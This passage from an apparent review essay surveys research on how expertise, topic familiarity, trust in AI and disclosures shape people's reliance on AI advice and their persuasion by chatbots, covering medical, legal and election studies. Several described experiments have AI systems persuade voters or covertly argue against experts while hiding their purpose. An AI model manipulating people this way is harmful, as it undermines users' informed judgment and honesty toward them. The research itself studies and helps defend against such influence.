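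Yu and colleagues also found that physicians rarely improved when the right diagnosis was missing from the list. A list without the right diagnosis was unlikely to help them, so this result doesn't show that the list misled them. The study is good evidence that non-specialists gain most from useful advice, but it doesn't establish who is harmed most by bad advice.

### Patients, clients and other laypeople

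Laypeople have fewer ways to check a medical answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a health website, and four physicians graded the answers for accuracy. In one of the three experiments, 96 laypeople read a mix of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written which. They judged 95 percent of the AI's high-accuracy answers, 87 percent of its low-accuracy answers and 81 percent of the doctors' answers to be valid. They were also about as inclined to follow the low-accuracy answers as the others.

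"Low accuracy" covered answers that most physicians had graded "maybe" or worse, so not all of them were plainly false. Participants imagined being the patient, and the researchers didn't measure participants' prior knowledge of the condition. A separate group of six physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally accurate. Three physicians who did know the source rated the AI's answers lower. This suggests labels can influence experts too, but it doesn't show how much because the two groups contained different people.

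Schneiders and colleagues found a similar preference in legal advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), laypeople who didn't know the source were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. Participants could tell the two apart better than chance, though far from perfectly. Because the experiments studied only laypeople and did not test resistance to planted errors, they can't show whether a lawyer would have spotted bad advice that a client accepted.

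Comparing doctors with patients, or lawyers with clients, means comparing studies that used different questions, errors and measures. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) applies the same measure to two such studies, comparing people's answers before and after misleading AI advice. The advice lowered accuracy among both non-experts judging art and dermatology professionals, so expertise did not protect people completely. But the two groups did different tasks, so even a clear difference between their drops in accuracy would not show how much expertise had helped.

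Other comparisons across studies have the same weakness. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The article contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall and more on its correct advice than its incorrect advice. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own specialty, while the nurses were judging short primary care cases, so the studies differed in both participants and tasks.

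### When relying on AI pays

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad may still do well to follow a source that is usually right, even if its advice is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly, while a beginner alone would get 50 right and an expert 85. Assume also that the model is no more likely to fail on questions that the user would miss.

If the beginner and the expert both follow the model every time, each ends up with 90 correct answers. The beginner corrects 45 wrong answers and loses 5 right ones, for a net gain of 40. The expert corrects 13.5 and loses 8.5, for a net gain of 5.

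Real users follow some advice and reject the rest. Let m be the model's accuracy and u the user's accuracy alone. Let a be the share of their own errors that users correct when the model is right, and b the share of their own correct answers that they abandon when it is wrong. Then:

change in accuracy = m(1 − u)a − (1 − m)ub

For the dermatology physicians, a was 0.643 and b was 0.354. The table applies those rates to both imaginary users.

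| Correct answers out of 100 | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50 | 85 |
| Following the model every time | 90 | 90 |
| Responding like the dermatology physicians | 77 | 91 |
| Accepting all good advice and no bad advice | 95 | 98.5 |

At these rates, the beginner would do better to follow the model every time, because a sceptical beginner misses 16 useful corrections and avoids only 3 mistakes. The expert does slightly better by being selective. If the model were right only 60 percent of the time, always following it would still give the beginner 10 more correct answers, but it would give the expert 25 fewer.

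Experts also start with more correct answers, so comparing percentage-point drops in accuracy can understate how well they resist wrong AI answers. In the X-ray study, students' accuracy fell 9.6 points from 59 percent, a loss of about a sixth of their correct answers. Qualified radiographers' accuracy fell 4.3 points from 69 percent, a loss of about a sixteenth.

The tutoring study fits this arithmetic. Its published averages imply that for every 20 examples, people without training gained about 1.9 correct answers from good labels and lost 1.0 to bad ones, while tutors gained 1.1 and lost 0.7. The untrained group therefore followed more wrong advice but still improved more overall, by 4 percentage points compared with the tutors' 2. That difference was not statistically significant, although Chen and colleagues emphasise that experienced tutors missed out by overriding correct advice.

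Other studies have found the same reluctance in professionals. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't establish why the physicians with access scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have dismissed good suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

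People who resist wrong advice may therefore just be reluctant to take advice in general. Liu found that the non-experts judging art who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. Some of the protection that comes with experience may also reflect this reluctance. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found that dermatologists' experience influenced whether they used advice at all, but not how much they changed their judgments once they did. By contrast, the qualified radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study changed their minds less often than students but still gained as much from correct diagnoses, 14.7 points compared with 13.0. If a larger study confirmed this, it would suggest that qualified radiographers can tell right advice from wrong, rather than resisting both.

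Even among specialists, the balance between the help and harm from AI support varies widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI support was associated with 477 corrected diagnoses and 32 losses of accuracy in 5,264 observations. The lung model was wrong only 2.3 percent of the time, which left few opportunities for harm.

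Experts who are accurate on average can also be close to guessing on some cases. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of detecting collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI help. On such cases, a specialist has as much to gain from a good model as a beginner does, and may be no better at recognising a bad model.

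Routine use of AI may also weaken the expertise that helps professionals notice its errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began routinely using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the change, but in only 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a different mix of patients could explain the drop.

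The calculations so far count all errors equally, which is reasonable if a model's mistakes are scattered. But suppose the 100 questions ask which of two drugs works better, and all ten of the model's errors favour the same manufacturer. The beginner originally made 50 errors by guessing, about 25 in each direction. Following the model every time reduces that to ten, but all ten favour that manufacturer. An expert who responded like the dermatology physicians would make about seven errors in the manufacturer's favour and three against. Both are more accurate than before, but both now lean toward the manufacturer, and the beginner's lean is more than twice as large.

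## Are unfamiliar subjects easier to influence than familiar ones?

Prior knowledge varies between subjects as well as between people. By the summer of 2024, most American adults had been hearing about Donald Trump for years, while few had given much thought to legalising psychedelic drugs. If knowledge makes people harder for an AI to persuade, an AI should change more minds about psychedelics than about Trump. It did so by a wide margin in the best-known experiments, but the two subjects differ in many ways besides familiarity.

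### Four votes in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models take sides before the 2024 US presidential election, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot question on psychedelics, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the three elections, participants rated their preference from 0 (strong support for one candidate) to 100 (strong support for the other), exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that backed a randomly chosen candidate, and then rated their preference again. The Massachusetts scale ran from "strongly no" to "strongly yes".

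| Vote | People compared | What the two groups heard | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | Case for Trump or case for Harris | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada | 766 | Case for Poilievre or case for Carney | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland | 523 | Case for Nawrocki or case for Trzaskowski | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Psychedelics, first rating 20 to 80 | 193 | Case for yes or case for no | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
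| Psychedelics, first rating below 20 | 99 | Case for yes or a control conversation | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Psychedelics, first rating above 80 | 209 | Case for no or a control conversation | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

The first four rows show the gap between two groups that heard opposite cases, so the average person moved only about half that distance. The last two rows compare people who heard one case with people who heard none. Comparing the 2.9 points for the presidential race directly with the 14.8 for opponents of psychedelics therefore understates the difference between the subjects.

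News coverage has confused which American voters moved more. Science News reported that Harris voters moved almost 4 points toward Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points toward Harris. But the regression in the supplement shows a larger effect among people closer to Trump. The two AIs produced a gap of about 3.7 points among people one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, compared with 2.1 points among people one standard deviation closer to Harris.

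The Massachusetts participants also rated their attitudes to other drugs. Among people who began between 20 and 80 on the ballot question, the two AIs produced a gap of 16 points in attitudes to legalising psychedelics in general and 9 points on drug legalisation overall. The gap on cannabis was only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. It may have been smaller because people were more familiar with cannabis, which was already legal in the state, or simply because the conversations were about psychedelics and an argument about one drug may not carry over to another.

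### Why did Americans move so little?

In replies to the journal's referees, included in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand offers three possible reasons for the small American effect. Participants had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris. The United States has two main parties, while Canada and Poland have several. And the American AI may have sent a mixed message, because its instructions were both to win over the other candidate's supporters and to discourage them from voting.

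The topics of the conversations also explain some of the difference between countries. Half of the American conversations were about a candidate's personal qualities, such as integrity, while the Canadian and Polish ones were all about policy. In the US, the gap was about 3.8 points after conversations about policy and 2 points after conversations about personality. The fair comparison is therefore between 3.8 points in the US and 10 in Canada and Poland, which leaves much of the difference unexplained.

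The researchers also asked people how they would vote that day. The American AIs changed support for their candidates by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with 8 to 10 in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. So the outcome scale, which runs from one candidate to the other and might mean different things in different countries, doesn't explain the smaller American effect.

The number of parties also looks like a weak explanation. If no candidate wins a majority in a Polish election, the top two go to a runoff, so the researchers asked about both rounds. The effects were larger with only two candidates, rising from 9.5 to 11.4 percentage points for one AI and from 6.3 to 13.3 for the other. A choice between two candidates evidently doesn't make people hard to persuade, but living in a two-party country still might, if it gives people stronger loyalties.

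The limited room to move on the scale matters more. Most Americans who supported the AI's candidate had already placed themselves at or near the end of the scale, so they could hardly move further. If all the candidate's supporters had moved as far as the opponents did, the American gap would have doubled at most, to just under 6 points overall or just under 8 in the policy conversations. That is still smaller than the Canadian and Polish gaps, which the limits of the scale must also have reduced.

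That leaves familiarity and polarisation, which are hard to tell apart because Trump and Harris were both well known and divisive. The Massachusetts results help a little. People who began below 20 on the ballot question moved about 15 points relative to the control group, even though they had expressed opinions nearly as extreme as those of many Trump or Harris supporters. An extreme opinion on an unfamiliar subject can evidently be easy to change. But the question did not name a candidate, so these people were not defending a politician they identified with, and weaker loyalty would explain their movement just as well as ignorance would.

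Another result fits the idea that familiarity matters. When the researchers told some of the models in Canada and Poland to persuade without facts or evidence, the gap shrank to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland, close to the American figure. This fits because facts people have already heard would add little to an AI's persuasiveness. Rand also concedes that people may have been "largely saturated" with information about the topic they discussed, because the researchers let them choose the one that mattered most to them. But all this evidence is indirect, since the researchers recorded people's interest and involvement in politics without testing what they knew about the candidates.

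### Two candidates in the same election

A comparison within one election avoids several of these problems. In *When and why are campaigns' persuasive effects small*, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that information about Joe Biden moved American voters more than information about Donald Trump. Both men were running in the same two-party election before the same polarised public, so neither the country nor the number of parties can explain the difference. Voters already had firmer beliefs about Trump, so new information added less to them.

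This is probably the best evidence that views of less familiar subjects are easier to influence, although it comes from written messages rather than AI. It also doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, because Biden and Trump differed in many other ways and researchers can't write exactly equivalent messages about two different people.

The same reasoning may help explain why campaigns usually have so little effect. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two of the *Nature* referees, cites Kalla and Broockman's earlier estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. By the time most advertisements appear in a presidential race, voters have already heard much of what they contain. A chatbot can answer a question the voter still has, so it may give the voter new information even about a famous candidate. The effect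 in the United States was small but clearly above zero.

### Borrowed elections

Researchers used unfamiliar subjects to study hidden influence long before chatbots became popular. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on the "search engine manipulation effect", the power of biased search rankings to change how undecided people would vote. Because American voters who are undecided about an American election are hard to find and may be unusual, Epstein and Robertson asked Americans about an Australian election. Epstein's later experiments did the same.

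*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extended this work from lists of search results to single answers, which are closer to what a chatbot provides. Its three experiments had 1,736 American participants. The researchers excluded anyone who claimed to know a lot about Australian politics, and the rest rated their familiarity with the candidates between 1.1 and 2.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Everyone read short, neutral biographies and said how they would vote, then looked for more information and voted again.

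In the first experiment, people could spend up to 15 minutes with a simulated search engine whose top results favoured one candidate. In the second, the search results were balanced, but an answer box above them contained a claim that one candidate was better. In the third, participants put one, four or six questions to a simulated voice assistant and heard biased replies. The researchers wrote nearly identical answers for both sides and swapped the names. For example, the favoured candidate was always the one who wanted closer relations with the United States.

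| Source of the bias | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| Search results | 44% |
| Search results and a matching answer box | 49% |
| Answer box above balanced results | 39% |
| One spoken answer | 44% |
| Four spoken answers | 60% |
| Six spoken answers | 66% |

Each percentage compares the votes a candidate gained with the votes that candidate had at the start. If half of a group initially favoured the candidate, a 44 percent increase would bring the share to 72 percent, a rise of only 22 percentage points. Even so, one spoken answer apparently moved about a fifth of the group. In the control groups, which heard a single answer favouring a randomly chosen candidate or an equal number favouring each, the vote shares changed by 7 percent or less.

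The participants' votes may not have meant much to them. In the answer box experiment, the bias changed how people would vote without significantly changing their impression of the candidates or how much they liked or trusted them. On a scale of voting preference from −5 to +5, the average moved from almost exactly neutral to about 1 point in favour of the promoted candidate. Someone who must choose without a preference will follow almost any hint, so a weak hint can produce a large swing in votes.

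Epstein and colleagues also tried to hide the bias from some voice assistant users by making the second answer favour the other candidate. Almost none of these users complained of bias, yet votes for the favoured candidate rose by 59 percent after four questions and 50 percent after six. Noticing the bias didn't reliably protect people. Those who noticed biased search results shifted more than those who didn't, while those who noticed a biased answer box shifted less. The experiments didn't control who noticed, so either difference could reflect the kind of person who pays attention.

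The American participants knew little about the Australian elections, but they also had no party loyalty, personal stake or existing preference in them. The researchers even left out questions about abortion and similar issues, because American party loyalties might have pushed people toward or away from a candidate. There was no Australian comparison group, and one would have differed from the Americans in all of these ways at once. The experiments therefore show how far a biased answer can move people who know and care little about a vote, but not how much of that movement is due to ignorance.

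### A flood barrier in an invented city

Language models have since replaced the simulated assistant, but researchers still look for subjects that participants know nothing about. Some experiments with partisan chatbots used obscure policy topics. For *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a subject. Their 407 British participants read about Harborview, a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. A group of experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

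They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which was told to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It was also told not to disagree with them openly or recommend a decision, though each answer ended by encouraging people to reconsider the budget. The counterarguments were the same for everyone, but the presentation varied. Some assistants were warm, with praise and emojis, and some explained their points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

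Between 54 and 60 percent of the participants who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5 percent of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. The published percentages imply that overall approval fell from about 70 percent to about a third. The assistant's style made no detectable difference to these decisions.

Confidence in the experts changed less. It fell most with the plain assistant that used no personal analogies. Adding either warmth or analogies alone reduced the shift by about 7 points, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. With the assistants that had only one of the two features, about 44 percent of participants lost confidence in the experts, while about 35 percent gained some. Most people who had accepted the experts' budget abandoned it, even though many people's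 confidence in the experts hardly fell. Results on an unfamiliar subject may therefore look very different depending on whether researchers measure decisions or degrees of belief.

Participants with higher AI literacy, measured by how familiar they said they were with AI terms, were more likely to follow the assistant and reject the budget, although they rated its competence lower. Their confidence in the experts did not shift significantly more or less than other participants' did. Yazan and colleagues warn that such self-ratings may partly measure confidence instead of knowledge.

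Because the city was invented, nobody had an opinion to defend or could be well informed. The experiment therefore shows that people who know nothing about a project will often follow an AI over experts, but it doesn't show whether they do so more often than people who know something. A flood engineer might have asked harder questions about the barrier, or might have found the assistant's case convincing and changed their view just as much.

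The study had no comparison group without an assistant, but this is a less serious problem. Some people would have changed their decision just because they were asked twice, but that can hardly explain why so many more moved toward the assistant's position than away from it. It matters more that participants had nothing to lose by mistakenly rejecting the experts' budget, since nobody lives in Harborview. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of consequences and the unfamiliar subject may together have made people easier to influence.

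### From subjects to people

Even a perfect comparison between subjects would not show that less informed people are easier to persuade. Suppose an AI shifts everyone's views by 3 points on a presidential race and by 15 points on psychedelics, regardless of how much they know. Views on the less familiar subject then move five times as far, but well-informed people move as much as everyone else on both. Conversely, people might move by 8 points on average on both a famous subject and an obscure one, while the informed move far less than the uninformed on each.

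On a subject that parties and newspapers have ignored, even people who follow politics closely may not recognise which side a message comes from, and so lose the defence that Zaller describes. They could then be as easy to persuade as everyone else, which would raise the average effect but shrink the difference between people. AI answers may also be less reliable on obscure subjects, because the AI has fewer sources to draw on.

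Rand told the referees that, in Lin and colleagues' data, people who were more involved in politics consistently shifted less, though even the highly involved shifted significantly. This is only a hint about the effect of prior knowledge, because the analysis was an exploratory causal forest and involved voters probably have stronger loyalties as well as more information.

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could support a better comparison between subjects because they covered 707 political issues in one country and used the same scale for all of them. If a separate group of people rated how familiar each issue was, an analyst could check whether the AI moved opinion more on obscure issues, after allowing for party division and how much room opinion had to move. The researchers also recorded each person's political knowledge, so the same analysis could test whether that knowledge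 reduced the AI's influence less on obscure issues.

### Assigning knowledge at random

To show that knowledge itself causes the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign who has it. None of the teams in this line of work did so. Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned a warning about AI, which is not knowledge of the subject, and Yazan and colleagues suggest varying people's prior knowledge in future research.

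The experiment would not be hard to run. Participants would be told that an invented city is considering a road charge. A random half would spend ten minutes reading about places that tried one, including those where it failed, while the other half read an equally long text on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then take a short quiz, state an opinion and rate their confidence. Finally, a random half of each group would talk to an AI that argues for or against the charge, while the rest talk to it about travel.

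To separate the effect of knowledge from that of confidence, a third group should read something that raises their confidence without teaching them much, such as a fluent article full of generalities. If this group resisted the AI as much as the briefed group did, confidence would explain the resistance. If their opinions moved as far as those of the group that read about a different subject, the facts in the briefing would explain it. The briefing might also shift opinions, so researchers need to measure opinions after the reading and before the conversation, and have the AI argue each side equally often.

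The study could also vary the AI's answers, with some making false claims that the briefing contradicts and others making only true claims but omitting an important fact from the briefing. This would test the suspicion that knowledge protects people better against falsehoods than against omissions. A third set of accurate, balanced answers would show whether briefed people judge evidence better or just change their beliefs less, whatever the AI tells them.

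The number of participants needed is manageable. If the AI moves unbriefed people by 12 points and briefed people by 8, adjusting for first ratings reduces the sample needed to detect that gap from the 4,900 calculated earlier to about 1,800. Adding the third reading group raises the total to about 2,700. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited many times that number.

Ten minutes of reading would not make anyone an expert, so a null result would be weak evidence about the effect of real expertise. Universities could test the effect of more extensive teaching. Suppose a course covers road charging and drug policy, and the teacher randomly assigns half the class to study each subject first. Halfway through the term, when each student has studied only one of the subjects, they all discuss both with an AI. Researchers could then separate the effect of a student's knowledge from the effect of the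 subject itself, which none of the comparisons between elections can do.

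## Do trust in AI and knowledge about AI matter more than knowledge of the subject?

No experiment has yet randomly assigned how much people know about a subject, but several have changed what people believe about the AI they are talking to. Researchers have told participants that a chatbot leans toward the other political party, has instructions to persuade them, or is a human being. These experiments can show how a belief about AI affects persuasion, which studies that only measure trust in AI can't do, because people who trust AI also differ in other ways from people who don't.

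### Trust as people report it

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief in it fell by about 20 percent. Orchinik and Rand cite this study and Lin and colleagues' election experiments as evidence that AI persuades people less if they distrust it.

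In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italians through four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of these ratings.

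The ratings may reflect goodwill toward AI as much as persuasion. People who trusted language models also found them more human, and participants' conviction in their original arguments changed little from week to week. Participants answered the trust questions before every conversation, so an impressive first conversation could have raised their later trust scores, rather than trust making the conversations more persuasive. People with a higher need for cognition also reported more change, although such people resisted better in the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues.

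*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found no clear pattern among 274 Americans whom an AI asked for money or advised on a hotel. The table shows these results alongside those from experiments described earlier, with 95 percent intervals in brackets where available.

| Study | How persuasion varied with trust in AI |
|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, pooled conspiracy experiments | Belief fell 2.1 points more for each step on a 7-point trust scale |
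| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, arguing for or against a conspiracy theory | Swing 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of trust |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Strongest predictor of self-reported opinion change |
| Aldahoul and colleagues, models told to argue a side | Odds ratio 1.20 times as large for each standard deviation (0.93 to 1.55) |
| Fan and colleagues | Odds of complying 1.12 times as high for each step on a 7-point scale (0.90 to 1.39) |

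The last two estimates point in the same direction as the others, but they are imprecise and not statistically significant. Someone two steps higher on Fan and colleagues' trust scale could have had anywhere from 19 percent lower to 93 percent higher odds of complying. The results therefore don't contradict each other. People who trust AI more are probably persuaded somewhat more, and small studies are likely to miss the difference.

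It is harder to tell whether trust predicts persuasion better than knowledge does. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' estimate for trust was more than three times as large as their estimate for education, but in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, interest in politics had a slightly larger estimated effect than trust. Education and interest in politics are both only stand-ins for knowledge.

Measured trust may partly be a proxy for personality. In Carrillo and colleagues' data, agreeable and extraverted people also reported more opinion change, and Yazan and colleagues found that agreeable people trusted their assistant more. An agreeable person may trust chatbots and also give way to anyone who argues with them. Yazan and colleagues also found that emotional trust in the assistant and trust in its competence predicted persuasion in opposite directions, so the two effects could cancel out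 in a study with a single trust question.

Trust may also depend on knowledge. The transport planner's neighbour can't recognise a mistake about road charges, so he may trust a chatbot because he has never caught it making one. Part of the effect of his ignorance would then come through trust, and an analyst who adjusted for trust would underestimate how much knowledge matters.

### Telling people that the chatbot is against them

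Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly changing how people see the AI. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control increases the supply and quality of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of their misconceptions with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to invent evidence.

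Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants saw no message about bias. The others read one of these:

- a general note that AI systems may be biased even though their makers try to prevent it
- a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party's views
- a heavy warning, which added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

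Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 points after the light warning, and by 0.86 points after the heavy one. The light warning reduced persuasion by 23 percent (9 to 35) and the heavy warning by 28 percent (16 to 40). Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4 percent dropped it entirely without a warning, compared with 22.1 percent with the heavy warning.

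The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28 percent. Participants qualified by agreeing at least moderately with a misconception, so regression to the mean could account for some of the change in their beliefs. If it accounted for 0.2 points in each group, persuasion would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34 percent.

People who read the heavy warning wrote more during the conversation and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured arguing by having another language model judge which participant in each pair of transcripts was more argumentative. They found little sign that warned participants lost interest or dismissed the AI, although dismissive replies were harder to measure reliably.

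The warnings changed persuasion much more than they changed general trust in AI chatbots, which fell by only 0.10 of a standard deviation after the heavy warning. People apparently became more suspicious of what ChatGPT would say about a political subject without concluding that chatbots are unreliable in general. A survey question about trust in AI would not measure most of this suspicion.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also report that the warnings' effect did not vary with people's self-rated knowledge of the topic. This doesn't show whether less informed people changed their minds more. Suppose that without a warning the less informed moved by 1.6 points and the better informed by 0.8, and that the heavy warning reduced both shifts by 0.34 points. The warning would have the same effect on both groups, even though the less informed moved twice as far without it.

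The same data could be used to address the question, because participants rated their knowledge of each topic before the conversation. An analyst could compare how much people with high and low ratings changed their beliefs when they got no warning, though that group had only about 500 people and there was no group without a conversation. The ratings are also a doubtful measure of knowledge, because everyone in the analysis held the misconception they discussed, so a participant who claimed to know a great deal about it was probably overconfident.

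### Disclosing a source and disclosing a purpose

The general note about bias, which advises people to treat AI systems as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth", had no detectable effect on persuasion. It appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. That version's estimates imply that the note reduced persuasion by at most about a sixth.

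Orchinik and Rand's general warning also didn't say which way the AI would lean, but it worked much better. In their first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the effect by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. A version that also told people which answer the AI would argue for reduced it by 3.5 points, which was not detectably different.

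The warnings clearly reduced opinion change, but the size of the reduction depends on how the results are averaged. Orchinik and Rand report an overall reduction of 48 percent. When they averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4), or about a quarter of the 8.4 points that opinions moved on average without a warning. The two calculations give different weights to the 32 comparisons in the analysis.

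Differences in wording may explain why one general message worked and the other didn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison's note described bias as a flaw that AI companies try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand's warning was about deliberate persuasion. The conversations differed too. Orchinik and Rand's participants discussed political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's AI was correcting misconceptions with truthful arguments, which may be harder to dismiss.

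Another experiment supports the idea that purpose matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that purpose. A third of participants saw no disclosure, a third saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose.

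| Disclosure | Average opinion change on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

After adjustment, seeing the instructions as well as the label reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (4.4 to 9.3) compared with seeing the label alone. The label alone made almost no difference, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. But 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew this, and 30 percent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

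The researchers told everyone that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who didn't see the disclosure had a clue to its purpose. That clue evidently didn't make them as wary as reading the instructions did. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's position, method and concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before. They expect that people might pay less attention to such disclosures once the disclosures become routine.

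A reduction of 6.8 points is larger than the gaps in *Just the Facts* between people with low and high education (about 5 points) and between people with low and high prior exposure to counterarguments (1.4 points). This suggests that beliefs about an AI's purpose can matter at least as much as these indirect measures of knowledge, though the experiments covered different subjects.

Other information about the source, such as an AI model's perceived national origin, seems to matter less (*The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, 2026).

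### Arguing less with a machine

Stanford University (2025) describes research by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people were more open to opposing views on policy when they believed the message came from an AI instead of a person. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI isn't trying to persuade anyone. If so, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure worked by correcting that belief. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala warns that people could be more receptive to AI messages whether or not the messages are accurate.

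*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on how people behave in conversations about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against each participant's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more.

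In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought its position was fixed. Tomaino argues that they therefore saw little point in arguing with it. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own position, which strengthens it, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade. Three other results support this explanation. The AI's persuasive advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, and also when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when people read a one-way message they couldn't answer.

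Studies on other subjects have not found the same advantage. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced these beliefs even when participants thought it was a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite this study as showing that the AI was similarly persuasive either way. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeeded despite being recognised as AI.

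The difference may come from the topics. Almost anyone can think of another reason to exercise in the morning, so someone who holds back from arguing gives up replies they could have made. Someone who hears a dozen unfamiliar facts about a conspiracy theory may have little to say in reply, whether they think an AI or a person is presenting them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, reluctance to argue with AI mainly makes people who know enough to argue well easier to persuade, which would narrow the gap between informed and uninformed people.

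An earlier debate experiment with GPT-4 is weaker evidence on the same point. According to Reason, participants moved further toward their opponent's position when they believed the opponent was an AI. The researchers speculated that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But participants had to guess whether their opponent was an AI, and some may have decided it was because its arguments were good.

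### Lessons about AI and about persuasion

A short warning teaches people little about how AI works. Fan and colleagues tested a longer lesson in which participants played the part of a language model in training by choosing the next word in a sentence, imitating model answers and picking the response that would earn a higher reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Both groups then interacted with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel.

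The lesson reduced the odds that people complied with the AI by 42 percent (4 to 65 percent). If half the control group had complied, about 37 percent of those who took the lesson would have done so. Average self-rated AI literacy was 55 out of 70 after the lesson and 51 after the video. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so the lesson did not protect people by reducing their trust more than the video did.

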